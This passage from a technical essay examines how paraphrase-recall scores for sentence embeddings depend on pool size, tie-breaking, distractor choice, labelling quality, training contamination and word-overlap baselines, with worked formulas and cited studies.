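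Whether A or B leads also depends on the choice of score. With 100 candidates, B leads on recall at 1, but A leads on recall at 10 and on mean reciprocal rank (0.63 against 0.55).

For paraphrases, I don't think the largest pool shows which model is better, because recall measures different things in the smallest and largest pools in the table.

A model can get high recall at k in a small pool by avoiding bad failures, but in a large pool it needs many queries for which almost no other sentence would outrank the paraphrase. The researcher has to choose the pool size, because there is no catalogue of all English sentences to rank, as there is of products when a shop tests its search.

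The formula also shows why recall figures from pools of different sizes are hard to compare. Suppose one paper reports 90% recall at 1 among 100 candidates. With 1,000 candidates of the same kind, the same model could score anywhere from 35% to 90%. It would score about 35% if $U$ is the same for every query, since $0.9^{999/99} \approx 0.35$. The score would stay at 90% if the correct paraphrase always ranks first for 90% of the queries and never does for the rest. A second paper's 75% among 1,000 falls inside that range, so a reader can't tell from the two figures which model is better, even if everything else about the tests matches.

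### Reversals in real searches

Recommender-system researchers have argued about this problem for years, because many of them rank the right item against about 100 random ones instead of the whole catalogue. Rendle gives an example with 10,000 items and five queries. One system always ranks the right item 100th. Another ranks it second once, and between 212th and 5,342nd the other four times. On the full catalogue, recall at 10 is 0 for the first system and 0.2 for the second, but against 99 random items it is 1.00 and 0.57.

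The same thing happens with real systems. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, compared film recommenders and found that small random pools made the worst one look best. Repeating the test wouldn't have helped, because the expected score itself was wrong. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, used data from an online shop with 172,756 products. One model's recall at 1 was 49.5% higher than another's on the full catalogue, but 1.6% lower against 100 random products.

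Text search is closer to paraphrase recall. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) compares an embedding model with BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. The figures are mean reciprocal ranks on a scale of 100, counting only the top ten results.

| Passages in the pool | BM25 | Embedding model |
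|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79.9 | 89.0 |
| 100,000 | 63.9 | 71.1 |
| 1 million | 40.1 | 42.2 |
| 8.8 million | 17.6 | 17.3 |

The final reversal is tiny, and a version of the model trained on harder distractors stayed well ahead of BM25 throughout. Some of the decline may also come from incomplete labelling, because the dataset usually marks only one passage per query as correct and a larger pool contains more unmarked good answers.

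To rule that out, Reimers and Gurevych filled the pool with random strings of letters, which cannot be correct answers. At least one string outranked the right passage for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings in the pool, and for 8.5% with 100 million. If $U$ were the same for every query, a failure rate of 2.1% would have grown to nearly 100% in a pool a thousand times larger. The much slower growth means that some queries are far more likely to fail than others, so real embedding models can resemble model B in this respect.

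A larger pool can also widen one model's lead over another. *VecDBLens* (Zhou, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models that embed both text and images, Qwen3-VL and CLIP, find the photograph matching a caption. On the Flickr30K collection, recall at 10 was 97% for Qwen3-VL and 90% for CLIP in a 5,000-item test pool, but 76% and 49% in the full pool.

### Converting a score to another pool size

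Converting to a smaller pool is easy if the researcher has kept the ranks. Suppose the paraphrase ranks $r$ in a pool of $C$, and someone draws $N$ of the $C-1$ distractors at random. The paraphrase comes first if all $N$ come from the $C-r$ distractors below it, which has probability

$$\binom{C-r}{N}\bigg/\binom{C-1}{N}$$

A paraphrase that ranks third among 1,000 candidates would rank first in a random subset of 100 that includes it about 81% of the time. Averaging this probability over all queries, as Zheng and colleagues do for classes, gives the expected recall at 1 for the smaller pool without any more searches. If two papers publish their ranks, their recall can therefore be compared at the smaller pool size, though differences in the kind of distractor would remain.

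Going the other way requires guesswork. A paraphrase that comes first among 100 might have a $U$ of 0.99 or 0.9999, and these lead to very different results among 10,000. Krichene and Rendle propose estimating the full-pool rank from the rank $\tilde r$ among $m$ sampled distractors:

$$\hat r = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde r - 1)}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the full pool. This correction helped them identify the right order of models more often, but it is coarse. With 99 distractors from a pool of 10,000, a sampled rank of 1 becomes 1 and a sampled rank of 2 becomes 102. No estimate falls between these, so the correction cannot tell second place from fiftieth. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) identifies the same lack of granularity as the reason that scores for small $k$ are hard to recover.

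Another approach is to learn how recall changes with pool size. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained a small neural network to estimate $U$ from the similarity scores while matching the accuracies seen at smaller sizes. In simulations, it predicted accuracy on up to 2,000 classes from as few as 100, with a median error below five percentage points in nearly all settings. But the larger set must come from the same population as the smaller one.

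Extending a trend line is riskier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used embeddings to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News. At 90% precision, meaning that 90% of its proposed matches were right, the search found 80% of matches among 10 candidates and 27% among 89,000. A straight line through those two results, plotted against the logarithm of pool size, reaches zero before 10 million candidates. Recall can fall to zero under a precision requirement, but expected recall at 1 stays above zero as long as some queries have a $U$ above zero, so a straight line must eventually give the wrong value for it.

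The simplest solution for paraphrase recall is to rank the whole pool. Hidasi and Czapp ranked all 172,756 products 887,369 times in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. If a test is still too slow, they recommend using fewer queries and keeping all the candidates, because dropping queries at random makes the score noisier without biasing it.

### How much information a score implies

Finding one sentence among 1,000 takes more information than finding one among ten. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts a number on this. If each of the $C$ candidates is equally likely to be the right one and the search errs with probability $e$ (one minus recall at 1), then the search result carries at least

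$$\log_2 C - h(e) - e\log_2(C-1)$$

bits about which candidate is right, where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. One bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. For 90% recall among 1,000 candidates, the bound is $9.97 - 0.47 - 1.00 = 8.5$ bits.

A search among $C$ candidates can demonstrate at most $\log_2 C$ bits, because that is enough to identify the item. Perfect recall among ten candidates therefore demonstrates only 3.3 bits, much less than 90% recall among 1,000 does. As the pool grows, the bound can rise even though recall falls. For Model B, pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 give recalls of 0.69, 0.50 and 0.45, and bounds of 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5 bits.

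None of these bits has to concern meaning. If each of 1,000 queries mentions a different city and its paraphrase repeats the name, a program that only matches city names achieves perfect recall and the full 10 bits. The bits also measure only the information needed to pick a sentence out of this pool, which can be much less than the sentence expresses. A low score doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information, since they may contain distinctions that cosine similarity misses.

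### The gap between first place and the top ten

Recall at 10 minus recall at 1 is the share of queries whose paraphrase ranks from second to tenth. For these queries, the paraphrase is among the ten nearest candidates, but at least one other candidate is nearer.

The skill searches of Wang, Wen and colleagues had a large gap of this kind. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest embedding model they tested, placed the right skill in the top ten 29.6 percentage points more often than it placed it first. One query was for the Bazett formula for correcting a heart measurement. The model ranked a calculator for the Rautaharju formula first, with a similarity of 77.79%, and the Bazett calculator second, with 77.66%. The calculators' descriptions differ mainly in the formula they name. The model's embeddings evidently captured the subject, but the formula's name had too little effect on the similarity.

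A gap can also have other causes. Model A treats every query alike, yet its gap is 9 points with 10 candidates, 63 with 100 and 46 with 1,000. A candidate that outranks the paraphrase might also be a second paraphrase that nobody labelled, or a hub that ranks high for many unrelated queries. The researcher has to read the higher-ranked sentences to find out which explanation applies.

### Ties

Two candidates can have exactly the same similarity to the query. This happens when the pool contains duplicates, when embeddings are averages of word vectors and two candidates differ only in word order, or when a low-precision number format rounds different cosines to the same value. The score then depends on the rule for breaking ties, which papers rarely state.

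If a model gives every sentence the same vector, all candidates tie, and recall at 1 depends on how the code handles ties. It is 100% if only strictly more similar distractors count as beating the paraphrase, and 0% if equally similar ones count too. Breaking ties at random gives $1/C$, the chance level, which is the right score because the vectors don't distinguish between sentences. Code that takes the first of several equal maxima also gives 100% if the paraphrase happens to come first in every list.

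Zheng and colleagues recommend breaking ties at random. A researcher can also compute the average effect of doing so directly. If $b$ distractors beat the paraphrase and $t$ tie with it, the query counts as $(k-b)/(t+1)$ of a success in recall at $k$, limited to between 0 and 1. For example, if no distractor beats the paraphrase and one ties with it, the query counts as half a success at $k=1$.

How ties are broken can greatly change a result. *MMLA* (2026) describes a memory system whose first version had an accuracy of 0.02 in one condition because its tie-break favoured outdated answers. A neutral tie-break raised the accuracy to 0.49.

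### Uncertainty when queries share a pool

For a recall of $p$ on $Q$ independent queries, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Q}}$$

A recall of 85% has a margin of error of 2.2 points with 1,000 queries and 7 points with 100. The formula for these margins is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 100 queries succeed, it gives a margin of zero, although a model with a true failure rate of 3% would get all 100 right about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem.

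But queries that share a pool also share its distractors, so their results are not independent. A single distractor that lies close to 50 of 1,000 queries can lower recall by up to 5 points, more than twice the margin above, and whether the pool contains it depends on chance. The usual interval describes how recall would vary with other queries against the same pool, and leaves out how it would vary with a different pool. This is why Zheng and colleagues treat accuracy on any one set of classes as random.

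A researcher with enough sentence pairs can divide them into separate pools and measure how much recall varies between pools. For instance, 2,000 pairs make 20 pools of 100, and the spread of the 20 recall scores reflects differences in both the queries and the distractors. These scores apply to pools of 100, though, not 2,000. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data with replacement, needs more care because redrawing whole pairs puts some paraphrases into the pool more than once, and the extra copies tie with the correct answer.

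Comparing two models is easier, because both can run on the same queries and the same pool. Suppose that out of 1,000 queries, both models succeed on 800, model A alone succeeds on 60, and model B alone succeeds on 30. Their recalls are 86% and 83%. If we treat these as separate samples, the difference is 3 points with a margin of error of 3.2, so it could be noise. Comparing the models query by query reduces the margin to 1.9, because the queries on which they agree no longer add to the uncertainty. Both margins assume the pool is fixed.

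The VecDBLens results show that comparing models by their separate confidence intervals can be misleading. Qwen3-VL had higher recall at 10 than CLIP in all five test pools, yet the 95% intervals for their average recall overlap widely, at 0.46 to 0.90 for Qwen3-VL and 0.32 to 0.73 for CLIP. The intervals are wide mostly because some pools were much harder than others for both models.

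## Choosing the paraphrases and the wrong candidates

The same vectors, closeness measure and scoring rule can give a score near 20% or near 100%, depending on which sentence pairs count as paraphrases and which wrong candidates the test includes.

### The same vectors on two test sets

Cífka and Bojar ran the same nearest-neighbour search on two collections of English sentences. One had 25,000 captions averaging 11 tokens, five for each of 5,000 photographs. The other had 102,000 translations averaging 28 tokens, 500 for each of 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences. A search succeeded if the query's nearest neighbour was a caption of the same photograph or a translation of the same sentence.

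Besides 30 translation systems, they tested two simpler sources of vectors: an average of GloVe word vectors, and InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Sentence vector | Captions | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 19.72% | 100.00% |
| InferSent | 26.21% | 100.00% |
| Lowest-scoring translation system | 4.64% | 98.09% |
| Random neighbour | 0.016% | 0.49% |

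Even the best of the 32 methods failed on nearly three-quarters of the caption queries, but a researcher who tested them only on the translations would conclude that all 32 represent meaning almost perfectly.

Chance doesn't explain the contrast, since a random neighbour is rarely right in either collection. Averaged word vectors score about 1,200 times chance on the captions. They score only about 200 times chance on the translations, but a perfect score there would be no higher.

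This happens because of how the groups were made. For each Arabic or Chinese sentence, people had built a network of interchangeable English phrases that could generate up to hundreds of thousands of translations. Cífka and Bojar drew 500 of these at random. Suppose a network offers 17 independent two-way choices, enough for 131,072 sentences. Two random translations typically agree on eight or nine of the choices, but the closest of 499 others agrees on at least 14 about 96% of the time. The nearest neighbour is then almost a copy of the query, while the distractors translate 203 other sentences, so recognising the vocabulary is enough to tell them apart.

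People describing a photograph choose different details. One might write "A man in a wetsuit holds a surfboard" and another "Waves break on a beach at sunset". Both can describe the same photograph without being paraphrases. Meanwhile, the caption of another of the 5,000 photographs may match the query almost word for word. If the search returns that caption, it counts as a failure even though it found the better paraphrase. The low caption scores therefore reflect both weak vectors and poor labels, in unknown proportions.

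Even the ranking of the two simpler methods was unstable. When Cífka and Bojar trained a classifier on four captions of each photograph and tested it on the fifth, averaged word vectors scored 34% and InferSent 32%.

### Adding altered sentences to the pool

Translation search had become too easy by the early 2020s. The usual test, xSIM, measures how often a search misses the right translation among 997 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of texts in about 200 languages. Chen and colleagues note that this error rate quickly reached zero for many language pairs. The 997 sentences have little meaning in common, so an encoder (a model that turns sentences into vectors) can often find the right one by its topic.

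Their harder version, xSIM++, adds automatically altered copies of the English candidates.

| Alteration | Example | Sentences added | Agreement when only these errors count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, opposites, stronger wording | "good shape" becomes "bad shape" | 1,868 | 63.09% |
| Names | "Charles" becomes "M. Smith" | 37,745 | 65.45% |
| Numbers | "88%" becomes "98%" | 3,476 | 60.73% |

The pool grows from 997 to 44,086 candidates. A bigger pool alone lowers recall, but the added sentences are also much harder to rule out than random ones. On average, the pool contains 43 altered versions of each query's right answer.

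To find out whether the harder test was also a better one, Chen and colleagues needed an independent way to rank encoders. For each of ten languages with little translated text, including Faroese, Igbo and Zulu, they used each of 11 encoders to search about 3.7 billion English sentences for translations. They trained a translation system on each encoder's results, together with public data, and scored it with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Comparing the encoders two at a time gave 55 comparisons per language and 550 in all. The encoder that did better on xSIM also did better on BLEU in 35.48% of these comparisons, while for xSIM++ the share was 72.00%.

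An agreement of 35.48% is lower than a coin toss would give, probably because the formula counts a tie as a disagreement, and two encoders with no errors tie. If so, part of the improvement comes from separating encoders that tied under xSIM, rather than from correcting wrong rankings. The improvement did not depend mainly on the number of altered names. They made up 88% of the additions, but leaving them out of the error count lowered agreement only to 71.45%.

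This is good evidence for using xSIM++ to choose an encoder for collecting translations. A wrong name or number in a collected pair trains the translation system to make mistakes, so it makes sense that resistance to such changes predicts BLEU. The result is much weaker evidence that the same pool measures meaning in general. All the searches went into English, and 450 of the 550 comparisons were between training stages of the same encoder design. BLEU also depends on the translation system and its other training data. In addition, a Zulu query shares few words with any English candidate, whereas in an English-only search, an altered copy of the query can share more words with it than the paraphrase does.

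*Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2024) used xSIM++ within English. The queries were sentences with social-media abbreviations, typos and slang, and the right answers were the same sentences in standard spelling. On a mixture of these changes, the encoder LASER had an average cosine distance of 0.05 between a query and its right answer, and an error rate of 13.2%. A version that reads individual characters reduced the distance to 0.01 but had an error rate of 15.7%. It more often placed one of the wrong candidates, an altered sentence, closer to the query than the right answer was.

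### Candidates that share part of the meaning

A distractor can also share part of the query's meaning. Peng and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of two sentences become steadily less similar as the sentences share less meaning. They first added increasing amounts of generated text to a sentence. Sentence encoders ranked the results extremely well, but the researchers attributed this to clues such as length and shared words, so they switched to swapping words within a sentence, which leaves its length and vocabulary unchanged.

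Each group has a query, its paraphrase and three copies of the query with one, two and three swaps. In one query, Bhagat Beni reports that Guru Arjan Dev attained enlightenment only through the Holy Word. The first swap is between the two men's names, the second between "also" and "only", and the third between "Word" and "enlightenment". The correct order is the paraphrase, then the copies with one, two and three swaps. The table gives results for 1,382 groups of sentences from Wikipedia.

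| Model | Paraphrase ranked first | Correlation with the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |
| SBERT, trained on paraphrases | 35.6% | 0.48 |
| SimCSE, based on BERT | 42.0% | 0.58 |
| SimCSE with word-by-word matching | 44.2% | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, reading both sentences together | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The last two models have the same correlation, yet one ranks the paraphrase first almost twice as often. A ranking with the paraphrase in second place and the altered copies in the right order has a correlation of 0.8 but counts as a miss for recall at 1. Graded candidates therefore give information that recall doesn't capture, but they can't replace recall. RoBERTa also had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on sentence pairs that included word exchanges of this kind.

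Single-vector encoders did better on 63 groups of Quora questions, ranking the paraphrase first 67% to 75% of the time. This may be because those paraphrases share nearly all their words with the query.

The number of swaps only roughly measures how much meaning is lost. Swapping the speaker and the guru changes who attained enlightenment, while swapping "also" and "only" changes the meaning less. After three swaps the sentence ends "attained Word also through the Holy enlightenment", and an encoder might rank it last because it is nonsense.

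### Where the paraphrases come from

How exact a paraphrase must be depends on the wrong candidates. Peng and colleagues give the example of Apple saying that "more than half" of songs were bought as albums, paired with a sentence that says "half". Among random sentences, the paraphrase is still clearly the best match. But if the pool also contains a copy of the query with one number changed, it is unclear whether the paraphrase or the altered copy is closer in meaning.

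The safest pairs come from people who set out to write sentences with the same meaning. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) includes 167 pairs from guidelines for annotating sentence meaning, such as "The disaster saddened the girl" and its passive form. These pairs are accurate but few and simple. The benchmark also has 600 pairs from news articles rewritten for different reading levels, which are more varied but noisier. A simplified sentence may leave out details, and its short words and plain style can show which side of the pair it came from.

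Other human-written pairs only happened to be similar, and people judged them afterwards. Michail and colleagues re-examined 338 pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for similarity. A semantics expert and a student disagreed on 56 of them at first. After discussion, they counted only 109 pairs (32%) as paraphrases. EvalRank takes its right answers from the top of such a scale, so they probably include many pairs that are similar in meaning but not paraphrases.

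Two captions of one image describe the same scene, but they may not mean the same thing. Captions tend to be similar in style and length, so these reveal less about the right answer, but a rare object can still identify it. If only one photograph in the collection shows a giraffe, the word "giraffe" is enough to find its other captions.

**Duplicate questions.** Two questions on a site such as Quora are duplicates if the same answer would satisfy both, even if their meanings differ. For example, "How do I lose weight quickly?" and "What is the best diet for losing weight?" could share an answer, although only the first asks about speed. A shared unusual product or place name often makes the match easy to find. Popular questions exist in so many versions that the pool probably contains unlabelled duplicates.

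**Back-translation** uses a program to translate a sentence into another language and back, which produces new wording with little effort. Michail and colleagues mention a collection of 50 million sentence pairs made this way. Either translation step can change the tense, choose the wrong sense of a word or drop a qualification. Peng and colleagues back-translated their sentences through German, then checked the results by hand and corrected those that were no longer exact paraphrases. Names and numbers usually stay the same, so matching them can identify the right answer even when all the other words differ.

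Language models can reword sentences heavily and mostly keep the meaning, though the evidence for this often comes from other models. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), Claude paraphrased 250 profiles made of tweets. GPT-4.1 accepted 244 of the paraphrases as faithful and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 230, so the two judges disagreed on at least 14. Models may also stay closer to the original than people do. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) cites an average similarity of 0.78 for human paraphrases and found more than 0.88 for model-written ones on all but one of its datasets. This comparison is only weak evidence because the texts were different.

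The paraphrasing prompt can also introduce clues. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) had Gemini paraphrase maths problems with every number and formula copied exactly, and used a program to reject any paraphrase whose numbers differed. This is necessary because a problem about 17 apples must not become one about 18. But if no other candidate contains a 17, that number is enough to identify the correct paraphrase. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a prompt with instructions to avoid negations and complete sentence fragments, which makes the paraphrases differ systematically from the originals in style and often in length.

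Such a clue can help or hurt, depending on the rest of the pool. If people wrote the query and all the distractors but a model wrote the paraphrase, a vector that reflects style will place the right answer farther from the query. If the distractors are model-written paraphrases of other queries, every candidate has the same general style and the clue disappears. To remove the clues from copied details and length, the researcher can choose distractors that have the same names and numbers as the right answer and are about as long. If the length matching worked, ranking the pool by length alone should give recall close to chance.

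### Paraphrasing a benchmark at evaluation time

*PTEB*, the stress test that rewords existing benchmarks, shows how much scores can depend on wording, though it doesn't measure paraphrase recall. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 writes the paraphrases, and the researchers ran the test six times with different random seeds.

Across nine English datasets of human similarity ratings, the five embedding models lost an average of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. The loss reached 10.5 points on STS12, where Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter embedding model fell from 81.4 to 67.2 and e5-mistral-7b-instruct took first place despite falling from 75.8 to 68.2. Scores rose slightly on STS22, whose texts average 461 words. The researchers suggest that a changed word matters less in a long text.

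These losses have two possible causes. The models may rely on particular words, or the paraphrases may have changed the meaning while keeping the old human ratings. Gemma 3 rated its own paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, and three other models gave them between 4.22 and 4.68. People didn't check the English paraphrases, but they rated 400 pairs in eight other languages, with an average of 4.05. Only 84% of the French pairs and 70% of the Hausa pairs reached the researchers' threshold of 3, and 13% of the Hausa pairs got a 0.

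The researchers also tried other paraphrasing models on one dataset. Gemma 3 reworded most heavily, and its paraphrases caused the largest losses for four of the five embedding models. This may be because the embeddings rely on wording, but the paraphrases could also have changed the meaning, since they had the lowest similarity rating of the three models compared. Human ratings of the English pairs would help separate the two causes.

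### Paraphrases that say different amounts

Even a careful paraphrase may not say exactly the same thing as the original. Wahle treats "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" as roughly equivalent in many settings, although only the first gives the breed. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases generally differ in how much information they carry. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowledge of the game, while "Can you play chess?" could also be about whether there is a board or whether playing would be socially acceptable.

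The argument comes from a dispute about comparing language models across languages. Other researchers had found that replacing sentences with paraphrases could change the results, and took this as a sign that the measures were unreliable. *Apples to Apples?* replies that a model shouldn't be expected to give two paraphrases the same probability if they don't say the same thing. It argues that translations vary less because they have to follow the original. In its experiment, a model's total probability for each sentence ranked English and German consistently across two independent German translations.

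That experiment covered only translations, so the claim about paraphrases rests on examples like the chess questions. Probability is also an imperfect measure of information in this sense. A model can assign a sentence a low probability because its wording is unusual, even if the sentence adds no information.

The argument matters most when the wrong candidates are hard to distinguish from the right one. A vector that records the difference between the chess questions should place them apart. This doesn't affect the result in a pool of unrelated sentences, where the right answer only has to be closer than the others. But it can make the model fail if the pool contains "Do you know how to play checkers?", which keeps the form of the question but changes the game. Most people would still choose the other chess question, but the researcher is then testing which difference matters more, and the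 answer may depend on the purpose of the search.

### Correct answers that nobody labelled

A pool may contain several good paraphrases of a query even though the dataset labels only one. If $M$ unlabelled paraphrases are as good as the labelled one, a model that represents meaning perfectly has no reason to prefer any of them. It ranks the labelled one first with probability $1/(M+1)$. If $M$ varies between queries according to a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, the expected recall at 1 is

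$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M+1}\right] = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

If one distractor in 10,000 is an equally good paraphrase, then with 1,000 candidates $\lambda$ is about 0.1 and the perfect model scores 95%. At the same rate, it scores 63% with 10,000 candidates and 37% with 25,000, the number of captions in Cífka and Bojar's collection. The real rate of unlabelled paraphrases in any collection may be quite different, but even a rare labelling problem can dominate the result in a large pool.

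Automatic editing can create the same problem. Swapping the names in "Ann phoned Bob" changes who made the call, but swapping them in "Ann and Bob arrived" keeps the meaning the same. A program that labels every swapped sentence as a wrong candidate will sometimes count a model's correct answer as an error.

People can also disagree about such edits. Peng and colleagues took their sentences from PAWS, a collection of word-exchanged and back-translated pairs. One pair labelled as a non-paraphrase is "In 1923, there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and "In 1923, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902". Michail and colleagues suspect a labelling error, because the numbers match and wz.1902 is a type of gun, though they concede that a very strict reader could defend the label. The label seems reasonable on a literal reading, since the inventory belongs to the gun in the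 second sentence.

The most direct remedy is to have people read the distractors that outrank the labelled paraphrase, without telling them which model produced the ranking. If the researcher is comparing several models, the readers should see the top candidates from all of them. Deleting every distractor with a high cosine to the query is quicker, but it also removes the near misses and favours whichever model supplied the cosines.

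### Test pairs seen in training

*PTEB* distinguishes two ways training can inflate a score. In data contamination, the training data include test items. In biased overtraining, developers focus training on the kinds of text and task they expect in the test, even if they never use its items.

Contamination is especially serious for embedding models because developers often train them on pairs of texts. If training has moved a query and its paraphrase together, their closeness shows that the training worked on that pair, but the model might not place a new pair close together. An ordinary language model may have read both sentences on the web, but this exposure is weaker because nothing marks them as a pair, unless a page lists the test pairs side by side. Searching the training data for exact copies is not enough to rule out contamination. *PTEB* cites earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter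 model reached GPT-4's level on benchmarks after training on reworded test items that the standard checks missed.

Michail and colleagues show how narrow training can mislead, although their model labeled pairs instead of ranking candidates. They trained XLM-RoBERTa on the PAWS training pairs and tested it on ten datasets. It mislabeled 15.2% of the test pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, but 54.1% of the 338 highly similar pairs. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would have been wrong for only 32% of those pairs.

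The wrong answers used in training also affected the error rate. Replacing a quarter of the PAWS non-paraphrases with random pairings reduced the average error across the benchmark from 27.5% to 26.3%. Replacing three-quarters raised it to 36.8%, and the model then accepted 85% of the pairs that human raters had scored as clearly different in meaning.

Generating new paraphrases for each evaluation, as *PTEB* does, makes it unlikely that a model has seen the exact wording. The researchers suspect that some models fit the English benchmarks too closely, partly because scores fell by an average of 2.7 points in English and 1.2 in other languages. But the drop doesn't measure contamination, since new wording can make a task harder even for a model that has never seen the original. A better check would use new paraphrases of sentences published after the model's training ended. If recall on these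 pairs is well below recall on an older collection with similar topics, lengths and amounts of rewording, contamination or overtraining is a likely explanation.

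## Shared words as a rival explanation

A vector that records only which words a sentence contains can score high on paraphrase recall. Paraphrases usually share some words, often including names and unusual terms, and randomly chosen distractors rarely contain those words. A researcher therefore has to find out how much of a score word matching could produce before attributing the score to meaning.

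### How word matching finds a paraphrase

A simple measure of lexical overlap is the Jaccard similarity. If $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of different words in two sentences, it is

$$J(x,y) = \frac{|W_x \cap W_y|}{|W_x \cup W_y|}$$

The Jaccard similarity $J$ of two sentences is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, call $1-J$ the "lexical deviation" of a pair and treat forms such as "met" and "meet" as one word. Their example pairs "Yesterday, Bob met Tom at the store" with "Tom met Bob yesterday while they were at the store". The sentences share seven of their ten distinct words, so $J$ is 0.7. Word order has no effect, so "Bob met Tom" and "Tom met Bob" have a Jaccard similarity of 1.

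The table scores some sentences from CounterFact, a collection of unfinished factual statements, against the query "The twin city of Cologne is". *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) includes these sentences among its samples. The last column uses the same ratio but counts each full name as 5, grammatical words such as "the" and "is" as 0, and other words as 1. These weights are invented, but search formulas such as BM25 also give rare words more weight.

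| Candidate | Relation to the query | Jaccard similarity | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the twin city of Cologne? It is | Paraphrase | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The twin city of London is | Near-miss distractor | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Thomas Arne died in the city of | Other distractor | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| The original language of Kondura was | Other distractor | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Both scores rank the paraphrase first without any information about what the words mean. The plain score ranks it only slightly above the sentence about London. The weighted score puts it well above that sentence, because the paraphrase repeats the name "Cologne" and the London sentence does not. A language model's vectors could also rank the paraphrase first for this reason if names have a large effect on them.

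Paraphrases written by a language model still share words with the originals. *SAUL* (2026) had a GPT model paraphrase 1,017 questions and measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, with gaps allowed. If the sequence has $L$ words and the sentences have $m$ and $n$, the score is $2L/(m+n)$. The average was 0.499, which for two ten-word questions means about five shared words in the same order.

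The paper also reports an average cosine of 0.929 between the embeddings of the questions and their paraphrases as a sign that the meaning survived. This is weak evidence, because an embedding that mainly reflects shared words would also give many of these pairs a high cosine.

### Baselines that know only words

The most direct control is to rank the same candidates by word overlap. If this baseline matches the model's recall, the test on these candidates gives no evidence that the vectors hold more than vocabulary, although the model may still represent meaning.

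*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranks two such baselines alongside its embedding models. One compares sets of words, and the other compares strings of three to five characters using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare items. Character strings catch related forms that whole-word matching misses, such as "inaugurated" and "inauguration". *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tests how embeddings respond to altered sentences. In its tests, TF-IDF did better than expected on one collection of texts, while some embedding models did much worse than others.

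Averaged word vectors are a more demanding baseline than an overlap score because they can also match synonyms, such as "serpent" and "snake". *Exploring RWKV for Sentence Embeddings* (2025) compared each layer of RWKV, a language model, with averaged GloVe vectors. If a model clearly beats this baseline, a list of words and their synonyms probably doesn't explain its score. But a model can't beat the baseline on a test so easy that averaged word vectors score 100%, as they did on Cífka and Bojar's translations.

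An untrained copy of the model is a useful third baseline. It has the same architecture and tokens, but its weights are random. Each token starts with a random vector, and random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another. Before the first layer, the cosine between two averaged sentences is therefore roughly

$$\cos(x,y) \approx \frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2\;\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

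where $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the number of times token $w$ occurs in each sentence. If every word is one token, the sentences about Cologne and London share five of their six tokens and have a cosine of about 0.83. Random layers then mix the vectors, but they add no learned knowledge of language.

Any recall from an untrained copy of the model comes from shared tokens, sentence length, the architecture or the pooling rule. The difference between its recall and the trained model's shows how much training contributed. But training might have taught the model only which words are synonyms, so a comparison with averaged word vectors is still needed.

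### Splitting the results and rewriting the paraphrases

A high average score can hide failures on pairs that share few words. In *Aiming beyond the Obvious*, Peinelt, Liakata and Nguyen (2019) separated "obvious" from "non-obvious" pairs in several datasets. Obvious pairs are paraphrases that share more vocabulary than the dataset's median pair, or non-paraphrases that share less. Non-obvious pairs include the paraphrases "Which is the best way to learn coding?" and "How do you learn to program?", and the non-paraphrases "What is meant by 'e' in mathematics?" and "What is meant by mathematics?" About 72% of the duplicate question pairs in the Quora dataset are obvious.

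The researchers then rescored systems from a 2017 competition on finding duplicate forum questions. KeLP, the system with the best overall balance of precision and recall, accepted 92% of the obvious duplicates but only 63% of the non-obvious ones. It rejected 83% of the obvious non-duplicates and 43% of the non-obvious ones.

Some of that decline may come from the labels. When the three researchers judged 100 Quora pairs themselves, their agreement was 0.64 for obvious duplicates and 0.09 for non-obvious ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. There were only 15 non-obvious pairs, but Liu and Soh found a similar problem in MRPC, a corpus of news sentences. Of the 3,900 pairs labeled as paraphrases in MRPC, 77% have at least one name or quantity that doesn't match. In one pair, one sentence reports a stock rising $2.11 to $21.51 and the other reports PG&E shares rising $1.63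 to $21.03. Pairs like this share few words because they report different facts, so a model is right to separate them, even though doing so counts as an error under the dataset's labels.

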